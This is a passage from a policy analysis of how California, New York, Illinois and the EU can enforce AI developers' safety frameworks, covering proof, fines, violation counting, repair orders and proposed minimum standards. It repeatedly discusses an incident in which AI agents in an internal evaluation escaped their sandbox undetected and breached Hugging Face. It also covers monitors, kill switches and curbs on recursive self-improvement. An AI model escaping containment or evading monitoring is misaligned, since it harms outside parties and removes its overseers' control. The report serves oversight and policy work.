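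### Testing each commitment that could have prevented the event

The investigator then lists every commitment in the framework that might have prevented the intrusion or ended it sooner. The next table shows four to look for. Each one matters only if the framework in force contained it.

| Possible commitment | What OpenAI has said | Records to request |
|---|---|---|
| Staff monitor internal tests of dangerous models | Its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations | Monitoring settings and any approval to leave these evaluations out |
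| Staff isolate the test environment from the internet | It had tested the sandbox, but agents combined previously unknown flaws to get out | Dated reports of the sandbox tests |
| Staff escalate signs that a model has evaded controls | A team saw such signs in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know of the message board | Messages and incident tickets from 26 May to 8 July |
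| Someone reassesses the risk before restarting a test after a security failure | Evaluations resumed before the company understood how far containment had failed | The approval to restart and the evidence behind it |

For each commitment, the investigator should decide whether the company kept it, broke it or never made it. OpenAI has admitted that it did not extend the safeguards on its public models to all internal evaluations. This is a serious admission, but it shows a breach only if the framework promised those safeguards. If the framework promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the investigator should look for a record that somebody decided the reduced protection was appropriate.

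OpenAI explains that it lowered its safeguards to measure what the models could do. That accounts for the lack of a filter that blocks hacking, because such a filter would have spoiled the measurement. But a monitor that alerts staff when an agent leaves its sandbox wouldn't have stopped the agent from showing its ability on the assigned task, so the investigator should ask for a separate justification for leaving out the monitoring.

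Hindsight can make a missing safeguard look more decisive than it was. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had improved its monitors for the investigation using what it learned from the intrusion. A fairer test would run the early July version on the same logs. This would help show whether any broken promise to monitor had made a difference, though it wouldn't affect whether OpenAI had broken one.

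OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a highest-severity alert that it was false. This later improvement doesn't prove that the company broke an earlier rule, and treating it as an admission would discourage companies from fixing problems. The new rule would be an excellent commitment to include in a framework, because an enforcer could check compliance against the time of each alert.

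The investigator should also read the confidential summary of internal-use assessments for April to June, if the company sent one. If the summary described the sandbox as secure after a team had seen agents reach the internet, the investigator would need to know whether the team had told the summary's author.

### What harm can and can't prove

A developer can follow its safety framework fully and still have an incident. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. If OpenAI had committed in its framework only to test the sandbox, and staff did so properly, the escape wouldn't breach that commitment. The escape might show that the commitment was inadequate, which is a good reason to change the framework but not to penalise the company for breaking it.

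The absence of harm is also weak evidence of adherence. At Texas City, operators exceeded the limits in nearly all earlier startups without causing an explosion. A manager who judged the crews only by accidents would have thought they were doing well until the day of the explosion. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute likewise concerned missing safeguards, and the critics didn't need to show that the model had hurt anyone.

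An enforcer can still use an incident to decide where to look. After finding that nobody monitored the evaluation that went wrong, they should check the monitoring on a random sample of other evaluations from the same months. If the monitor was off in one of 30, somebody may have made a mistake, but if it was off in 25, the company was running most of its tests without monitoring and the agents' escape exposed an existing practice.

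## Proving a breach, setting the penalty and requiring repair

Once an enforcer has found that a developer left out a promised safeguard, someone has to decide which part of the law the developer broke, how large the fine should be and how to make sure the developer adds the safeguard. In California, the Attorney General must bring the case in civil court. SB 53 sets no special standard of proof for these penalties, so the ordinary civil standard should apply, which requires the state to show that the breach more likely than not happened.

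### The four grounds for a penalty

The California Legislature listed four ways in which a large frontier developer can become liable.

| Ground | What the state has to prove | What the company will probably dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or transmit a compliant document | The document was due, and it was missing, late or incomplete | Whether a vague passage is enough to cover a required topic |
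| Making a materially false or misleading statement | What the company said, why it was wrong and why that mattered | Whether the statement was reasonable and made in good faith |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | The event fits one of the four definitions, and the developer discovered it and missed the deadline | Whether the event fits, and when staff discovered it |
| Failing to comply with its own framework | The text in force, the event that triggered the duty and the missing action | What the text means |

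The first ground is usually the simplest to prove, since anyone can see that a company's website has no framework or that a transparency report leaves out test results. This ground also covers the confidential summaries of internal use, but outsiders can't tell whether a company sent those.

The incident ground may produce few cases. Pho reported that the state decided even the intrusion into Hugging Face fell short of the reporting threshold. When an event qualifies, California's 15-day reporting period runs from discovery, and a company could say it was still working out what had happened. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a similar rule in New York, so a company in either state can't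 postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only *large* frontier developers. The act sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that make false statements about catastrophic risk or fail to report incidents. If a start-up with $400 million in revenue lied about the dangers of its model, the Attorney General would have to sue under another law.

New York uses the same four grounds, and Illinois adds a fifth, failing to have the annual audit done. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm from an incident. That could matter in a lawsuit over injuries, but it shouldn't help a developer that skipped a promised test, because the state doesn't have to prove harm.

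### Proving that nobody tested the filter

In the invented example, the company had promised outside testing and a committee review before releasing any model with high cyber capability. Engineers replaced the filter on one such model after the test, and the company released the model with the new filter on 14 May.

The state would have to prove four facts:

- the promise was in the framework in force on 14 May;
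- the company had decided that the model had high cyber capability;
- the released model used the new filter;
- nobody outside development had tested that filter before the release.

The company's own files should be enough to prove the first three. The fourth is harder because it requires proving a negative. The state could produce the full test log, show that it contains no run on the new filter, and ask the head of testing to confirm under oath that the log is complete.

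The state wouldn't have to prove that the filter was weak or that anybody meant to break the promise. In Europe, though, the AI Act's rule on fines (European Commission, *Article 101*) applies only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently".

The company could still contest the facts. It might say that the new filter was a minor update that didn't need a new test. The state should then look at how staff handled earlier updates, because a company that retested after a similar change in March will struggle to call retesting unnecessary in May. If the company says that another team ran the test, the state should ask for the test records and check where that team sat in the organisation. The hardest claim to answer would be that the old test was good enough because both filters work in nearly the same way. The state would need an expert to compare the filters, and its case would be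 stronger if the framework used the words "the final safeguards".

### The good-faith exception

SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to "this subdivision", the one on statements, so it doesn't cover missing documents, late incident reports or departures from a framework.

Suppose the company's transparency report stated that an independent team had tested all the released safeguards. If the employee who wrote it relied on the testers' report and had no reason to know about the filter change, the exception may protect the statement, but it wouldn't protect the release of an untested filter. If the employee had seen the change record and forgotten it, the statement might be honest but not reasonable, so the company would probably lose on the statement too.

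The same distinction would matter in a case like the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If the critics read the cyber clause correctly, a sincere and reasonable misreading could excuse OpenAI's public statement that it had complied, but not any missing safeguards.

This distinction seems sensible. A company that risked a fine for every honest error in a long system card would publish less. But if good faith excused conduct as well, almost any developer could say it intended to follow its framework, and the state would have to prove what its managers were thinking. A court can still consider honesty when it sets the fine, because SB 53 makes the amount depend on the severity of the violation.

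Business groups wanted more protection than this. *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis from September, quotes a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for enforcement to focus on material failures. The final act includes neither. The objection to the fine is weak, since $1 million is the maximum and a trivial error should cost far less. A correction period would be reasonable for a document missing a required paragraph, but it would work badly for tests that have to happen before a release. A company could launch on time, run the test seven weeks later and owe nothing, despite having exposed the public to the risk in the meantime.

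### The maximum fines

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one |
| EU, AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million in the same late round of amendments that added the good-faith exception and removed independent audits. New York reduced its limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. When the Illinois act was signed, state Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning, according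 to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company with that much revenue in all four quarters could face a European fine of about $2 billion.

Under Article 101, the EU can also fine a provider for obstructing an investigation, for example by ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company mishandled a risk, so a provider that hides a test log could be fined as much as one that skips the test. SB 53 has no such penalty. If a developer resists a subpoena, California has to ask a court to enforce it.

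European cases may be slow, however. The European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the reply before it imposes a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, gives the provider at least 21 days to respond and a right to see the Commission's file. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuing or repeated. Each formal step, such as a request for documents, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

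### What counts as one violation

None of the three state acts defines a violation of a framework, and no court has yet decided how to count violations. The counting method could change the maximum fine more than a hundredfold.

Suppose the company in the example released three models with high cyber capability on 14 May, all using the untested filter. An outside team tested the filter on 13 June, so the models were on the market for 30 days without the test. The company also broke the second half of its promise, because the committee reviewed results for the old filter.

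| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure to comply with the framework | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each broken clause (testing and review) | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each day | 30 | $30 million | $88 million |
| Each model on each day | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |
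| Each clause, for each model, on each day | 180 | $180 million | $538 million |

The last column assumes that every violation after the first counts as "subsequent", even within one lawsuit. A court might instead reserve the $3 million figure for developers it had already penalised. A first lawsuit in New York or Illinois would then yield no more in penalties than one in California.

Counting by model fits this promise best, because the company said it would test the safeguards before releasing "a model" and then released three without doing so. Counting by clause is also reasonable, since testing and review are separate tasks that different people failed to do. Combining the two methods would give six violations.

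Counting by day is harder to defend here. The company promised to act before the release, so the breach was arguably complete on 14 May. New York and Illinois also set an explicit fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, and a developer would argue that legislators would have done the same for framework breaches if they had wanted daily fines. The daily count is more convincing for a continuing promise, such as one to monitor all internal use of a dangerous model, because a company can break it again each day.

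Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps the state. The developer would reply that a company deserves fair warning before it owes $180 million for one filter. A judge who agreed could accept a high count of violations and then set a low fine for each. The state should therefore give the court several possible counts of the violations, with the total fine for each, and explain why the breach was serious. A manager who knew about the new filter and refused to delay the launch did something much worse than an engineer who forgot to tell the testers.

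Under other laws, the way courts count violations has greatly affected the size of penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, but in 2022 a state appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial court had set $1,250 for each violation and counted violations largely by how many times the company circulated its misleading materials.

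### When breaking a promise pays

If only fines are counted, a company profits from a breach when *G* > *p* × *n* × *f*, where *G* is its gain from the breach, *p* is the chance of a penalty, *n* is the number of violations and *f* is the fine for each violation.

Suppose that skipping a test lets a company launch early and earn $50 million more, which is about six and a half hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If the chance of a penalty is 20 percent and a court imposes the full $1 million per violation, the expected fine is $200,000 per violation, so the breach is unprofitable only if it counts as more than 250 violations. Even the most aggressive count in the example, 180 violations, gives an expected fine of only $36 million.

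| Maximum fine | Violations at which the expected fine equals a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| $1 million each (California) | 250 |
| $1 million, then $3 million each (New York and Illinois) | 84 |
| $10 million each (SB 53 before the cut) | 25 |

Better detection helps, but it can't make up for a low fine. Even if California caught and penalised every breach, it would take more than 50 fines of $1 million to outweigh a $50 million gain. The fine is a better deterrent when complying takes little effort. Few managers would risk $1 million to avoid writing up a meeting or running an afternoon's test, and many breaches of a framework are probably of that kind. The fine is weakest when a test would delay an important launch.

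A low maximum fine also gives the state little reason to sue. The legislative analysis estimated that enforcement staff at California's Department of Justice could cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A contested case against a company with excellent lawyers might cost the state more than it would recover from a single fine.

But a developer could lose more than the fine. Customers might leave, investors might demand explanations, and anyone injured later could cite the breach in a lawsuit. With one violation and a 20 percent chance of a penalty, the other losses would have to reach $249 million to offset the $50 million gain. Losses that large are plausible for a company whose largest customers are banks and governments.

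Research on other industries suggests that companies suffer much larger reputational losses when they deceive investors than when they endanger other people. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in penalties, which left little sign of a separate reputational loss.

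Skipping a test for catastrophic misuse mostly endangers people who have no dealings with the company, so the pollution study is probably the better guide. A false claim about the test is closer to accounting fraud, because customers and investors may have relied on the claim. The state can increase the company's losses from a breach by publishing a clear explanation of which promise it broke, since customers can't react to a breach they don't understand.

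Lawsuits over injuries are also an unreliable deterrent. The largest claims would follow a catastrophe, when the damage might exceed everything the developer owned, and a developer that skipped a test would owe nothing if no injury resulted.

### Getting the safeguard fixed

Under American workplace safety law, an OSHA citation sets a date by which the employer must correct the hazard. The employer must then certify the correction, and for more serious violations may have to send evidence such as photographs or repair receipts. If the hazard remains after the deadline, OSHA can add a fine for each day.

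SB 53 itself provides only a civil penalty for breaching a framework. A company could pay $1 million and keep selling the model with the untested filter. Legislators seem to have left out court orders to fix a breach deliberately, because the same act lets courts issue orders to protect employees from retaliation. Illinois and New York also list only fines for framework breaches.

To make a useful repair in the example, staff should test the filter and also check whether other released models have untested filters. They should then fix the cause, for instance by changing the release software to block a launch unless the version numbers in the test report match those in the final model. A few months later, someone outside the team should pick several releases at random and confirm in the logs that the block works.

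BP's Texas City refinery shows why that last check matters. In 2005, OSHA fined BP $21.4 million over hazards there, then the agency's largest fine, and BP agreed to correct them. After inspectors returned in 2009, OSHA concluded that much of the work was unfinished. It issued 270 notices for failing to correct earlier hazards and cited 439 new wilful violations, proposing $87.4 million in fines. BP said it had complied with the agreement, but in 2010 it paid $50.6 million to settle the 270 notices and committed at least $500 million to further safety work. The 2005 fine and agreement hadn't been enough to get the refinery repaired on time, but OSHA could penalize BP again because it had a list of specific repairs to check.

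The EU has better tools for requiring repair, because a provider that ignores a European Commission request for measures under Article 93 of the AI Act risks a separate fine. But the provision on requesting compliance refers only to Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, while the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk are in Article 55. To require a specific safeguard, the Commission would probably have to evaluate the model first and find a "serious and substantiated concern". That could take months, and the evaluation might show that a filter worked well even though the company had never tested it.

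In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The July procedural rules let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests an infringement. It can also reopen a closed case if a provider breaks a commitment that the Commission made binding.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Attorney General may be able to obtain a repair order by combining SB 53 with the older Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to order a company to stop an unlawful practice. Courts have long let the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful practice under that law. The state could therefore argue that a developer that breaks SB 53 by ignoring its own framework has also broken the Unfair Competition Law.

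A developer would object that the legislature chose a fine as the only remedy for this kind of breach. The state could answer by citing SB 53's provision that the act doesn't "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The state seems to have the better argument, although no court has ruled on it. In his current suit against OpenAI, Bonta seeks an order under the older law but doesn't rely on SB 53, so the case may not settle the point.

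The older Unfair Competition Law also gives the state more time to sue, allowing four years. California generally allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the state, and SB 53 doesn't set a longer period. If an employee reported a skipped test 18 months after the release, a claim for the SB 53 fine might be too late. The Unfair Competition Law also applies to smaller developers, which SB 53's penalty clause leaves out, and local prosecutors can use it.

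A judge may be reluctant to supervise technical work. An order to "follow the framework" would only reopen the dispute about what the framework means. The state should ask for an order that a court can check, such as one barring the developer from releasing any model with high cyber capability until an outside team has tested the final version of every filter.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

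The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies anywhere in the country for unfair or deceptive practices. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC had sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) links the demands to growing public concern about frontier models.

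The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are each more than 50 pages long and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The commission also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to legally compel senior executives to answer questions.

Asking for marketing and safeguard records together makes sense in a deception case, because investigators can compare what a company told the public with what its staff did. That comparison could include a published framework. The commission would still have to show that a promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is easier to show for a claim that a chatbot is secure than for a clause about committee review. A company that broke a framework few customers had read might therefore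 be liable in California but not under federal law.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act of this kind. Its main tool is a binding order, often lasting 20 years, with large penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order may suit AI safety well, since it can require a working program and outside checks. But the investigation could end without any action, and the commission has proposed overriding some state AI laws, so California shouldn't wait for it.

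### Settlements with monitoring

Most developers would rather settle than let a court examine their test logs in public. A settlement also lets the state obtain repairs that SB 53 doesn't expressly allow a court to order. The developer might pay a smaller fine in return for fixing the release process by a set date and giving an outside monitor access to its records. If a court approves the agreement as a judgment, the state can return to the same judge if the developer falls behind on those commitments.

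Monitoring can fail too. Facebook settled a privacy case with the FTC in 2012 under an order that required outside assessments every two years. It hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively between 2015 and 2017. During that time Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order. A new order let the FTC approve and remove the assessor, and required the assessor to do its own sampling and testing rather than rely mainly on what managers said.

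An AI settlement should set the terms for the monitor from the start. The state should approve the monitor, and the monitor should choose which releases to examine and send reports to the state without the company editing them first. The company can pay the monitor, as long as it can't replace the monitor after an unwelcome finding.

A settlement can also specify how to count violations. The parties could agree that each release of a model with an untested safeguard is one violation, with a penalty of $20 million plus $5 million for every further week the model stays on the market. The company would then know the penalty for skipping the test before it chose a launch date.

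## Deciding whether the state should set minimum standards

A settlement can impose a heavy penalty for skipping a test, but only if the company promised to run it. Almost everything an enforcer can do under SB 53 depends on what the developer itself has written. California's government began to reconsider this approach in autumn 2026, and in December legislators introduced bills that would change it.

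### Three ways to regulate

A state can enforce each company's own framework, as SB 53 does. It can add minimum standards that every large developer must meet, whatever its framework contains, or require a company to get official approval before it trains or releases a model. A law can combine these designs, as the refinery rule does.

In the case of the untested filter, California has a case under SB 53 only if the framework promised a test of the final safeguards. A minimum standard could instead bar everyone from releasing a model with high cyber capability until an outside team had tested the final version of every safeguard. The state could then prove the breach with the same logs, and the company couldn't avoid the requirement by amending its framework. Lawyers would still argue about what the rule meant, but each answer would apply to the whole industry instead of one framework. Under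 an approval system, the state would have to prove only that the company released the model without permission, or that the released version differed from the approved one.

| Design | What an enforcer has to prove | How an implementation gap can survive | What the regulator has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own framework | The company broke its promise | Staff produce the paperwork without doing the work, or the company promises very little | What the text means and whether the records match it |
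| Minimum standard | The company didn't do what everyone must do | Staff do the least that satisfies the rule | Which practices are worth requiring |
| Approval in advance | The company went ahead without approval or departed from its terms | Staff stop following the approved plan once they have permission | Whether the model is safe enough |

Even if the regulator had approved the model on 10 May, the engineers could still have replaced the filter on 11 May, and somebody would have had to notice the change.

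The wording of a minimum standard matters as much as having one. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a federal bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because an inspector could ask for a drill and time it. A rule that required "reasonable" protection against catastrophic misuse would be about as hard to enforce as Google DeepMind's promise to reduce risk to "an acceptable level".

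### The case for frameworks that companies write themselves

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, defends the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave the public at serious risk. Singer and colleagues argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by letting companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

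Governor Newsom had a similar concern in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. A California Assembly legislative analysis quotes him as saying that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". It calls the later SB 53 a "light-touch approach".

The worry about speed is justified, and SB 53 is the best example. Legislators wrote fixed definitions of a critical safety incident in 2025, and within a year the state had concluded that the intrusion into Hugging Face didn't meet any of them. A minimum standard written at the same time might have become outdated just as quickly, for example by requiring careful tests before public release but not covering the internal evaluations in which the models escaped. But speed is mainly an argument against putting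 technical detail in a statute. An agency with the power to write rules can revise them in months, as New York's new office will be able to do.

Disclosure has so far worked less well as a source of evidence. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) points out that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents comes from the companies' voluntary reports. The confidential summaries of internal use may contain better evidence, but a legislator deciding what to require next can't simply read them.

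Published frameworks also help by giving regulators evidence of which practices are feasible. If four of the five leading developers already test their final safeguards before release, a regulator has good reason to think the fifth can do so too, and can require it. Singer and colleagues expect rules to develop over time. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want California to strengthen outside evaluation and incident reporting. Their case is therefore compatible with minimum standards, as long as the state has learned enough to choose good ones.

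### California's November recommendations

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered the state's Government Operations Agency to study tougher rules. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. It asked whether four changes would be feasible and effective:

- placing independent verification organisations inside developers' labs;
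- having such organisations verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more losses of control.

The order also brought forward work on SB 813 and AB 1405, the two auditing laws Newsom had just signed. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and begin work on the auditor register by December 2027. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

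The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. It also recommends that companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, report more incidents, and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. Under its recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

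The report also goes beyond the order's list by recommending that the state be able to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The concern is that people would no longer know how models were being built, and would eventually lose control of them. Ordinary pre-release tests could come too late, because a model might already have helped build the next one.

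Some of the proposals would repair weaknesses in SB 53. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects comments from supporters and contains no criticism. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, says the report calls for state authority to require corrective action. With that power, California could order a developer to test the filter instead of only collecting $1 million. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, agrees with the report that a company spending heavily on research should count as a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. SB 53's framework duty would then cover the well-funded newcomer it now misses.

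Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the evaluators. Those decisions could determine whether the scheme works. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who hid most of the violations.

The emergency shutdown power would be easy to enforce once the state had used it, because it is easy to tell whether a company has turned a model off. But somebody has to know about the danger first. OpenAI's staff took more than a week to connect their agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face, and a state official with a shutdown power would have had no reason to use it during that time. A developer also could not shut down stolen copies of a model running on the thieves' own computers. Monitoring, security and fast reporting therefore matter more than the shutdown power.

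### The bills of December 2026

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December, the day the new legislative session opened. The bill would require developers by law to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. Under SB 53, a duty to assess internal use has to come from the company's own framework.

Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, so companies could not choose friendly ones. The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Its definition of a critical safety incident would cover incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report one, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company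 disclose information about it.

State Senator Josh Becker introduced a separate bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that leading developers would have to publish monthly figures on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the share of computing power companies use for recursive self-improvement and impose a waiting period before they could use a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, which he didn't name, and that the cost of the evaluations was still undecided.

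Accounts of the bill differ on when the limits would apply. That first report describes a standing cap, but Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes powers the office could use only after finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to consider less burdensome options. The difference is large for an enforcer because a company can break a standing cap from the first day, but it has no duty under a conditional power until officials have gathered evidence and probably defended their findings in court.

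One advantage of regulating computing power is that companies already measure it, and auditors can compare their reports with electricity use and billing records. It is much harder to classify what the computing power is used for. If engineers use a model to find bugs in the software that trains its successor, the company could call that security work or self-improvement. If the state required a minimum share for safety, a company could also easily waste it by running the same undemanding test thousands of times.

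Another weakness of capping the share of computing power is that the permitted amount grows with the company's total. Suppose a company uses one million chip-hours a month and may devote 5 percent, or 50,000, to self-improvement. If it doubles its computing power, the same cap allows 100,000. The quarterly review could correct this, but only if the office tracks the total as well as the percentage.

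State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced one bill to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement and another to require continuous oversight by outside evaluators. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would also create safety standards and ensure developers have emergency shutdown plans. A complete pause would in some ways be easier to enforce than a percentage, because the investigator would look for any prohibited work instead of measuring how much there was. But there would be more disagreement about what counts as prohibited, since AI already does a lot of ordinary programming at these companies.

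None of these bills is law, and legislators may change all of them. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

Congress could also adopt a different approach nationwide. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. California could then lose its own rules in exchange for a federal power that an administration might choose not to use.

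### OpenAI's request and the charge of a moat

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face intrusion. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, to catch serious incidents such as break-ins. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

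A legal requirement to monitor models' written reasoning would be a useful minimum standard. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models' reasoning in July. If the law had required it to, an enforcer could have proved a breach from the monitoring settings without first finding a promise in OpenAI's framework.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller competitors would have to pay for more staff, technology and review committees. OpenAI had made much the same argument about compliance costs in its 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". The burden is real, and OpenAI says its new safeguards took substantial engineering work, used meaningful amounts of computing power and delayed its research.

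Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. How much they shield OpenAI from competitors depends mostly on which companies the rule covers. AB 1's threshold of $100 million in research spending would reach some companies that SB 53's revenue test exempts, so the objection is stronger there. Still, having few customers doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous, and a company that spends that much on frontier research can afford to leave its monitors on.

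A common minimum could also help careful developers. Anthropic has dropped a voluntary commitment because of competitors, and OpenAI reserves the right to lower its voluntary safeguards for the same reason. If every developer in the market has to meet the same standard, a company loses less by meeting it. California can't bind developers with no connection to the state, so some competitive pressure would remain.

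The standard might also lead companies to promise less. A lawyer who now advises against specific promises could point to the state's minimum and advise the company to promise only that. If the state sets a minimum, it would do best to raise it as better practices spread and to keep requiring companies to publish and follow a fuller framework.

### Making the company prove its case first

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board pressed for the most demanding of the three designs after a badly corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012. Nineteen workers narrowly escaped the vapour cloud and fire, and about 15,000 people in nearby communities sought medical treatment. Chevron's specialists had recommended closer inspection of such pipes years earlier, but managers hadn't followed the recommendation for the pipe that failed. The rupture happened even though the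 refinery was in Contra Costa County, whose engineers inspected company programs far more often than OSHA did.

The board's investigators proposed that California adopt *safety cases*. A safety case is a company's detailed argument, supported by evidence, that it has identified the major hazards of a particular site and reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The company must convince the regulator before it operates the site. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

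A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Google DeepMind now decides for itself whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Under a safety case, it would have to persuade the regulator, which could refuse approval simply because the argument was unconvincing. The regulator could also reject a vague application, so companies would no longer benefit from writing vague frameworks.

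In January 2014 two of the board's three members voted to postpone the proposal. A safety case regime needs a regulator with enough specialists to challenge a company's engineers, and American refinery regulators had too few. In 2017 California instead adopted stricter refinery rules that kept the structure of process safety management and added requirements, such as assessing how reorganisations affect safety.

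A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case was full of errors and failed to identify the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway. An AI developer that has released ten models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption in its eleventh application.

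Deciding when to require approval is harder for AI than for an oil platform. A regulator that approved models only before release would have had no say over the evaluations in July, because the main model involved was for internal research. Approval before training would come early enough, but the company couldn't test the model yet, so it would have to argue from its predictions of what the model could do and from the strength of its containment. Requiring approval once staff can test the model, but before large-scale internal use, seems most workable.

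### Whether regulators could do the work

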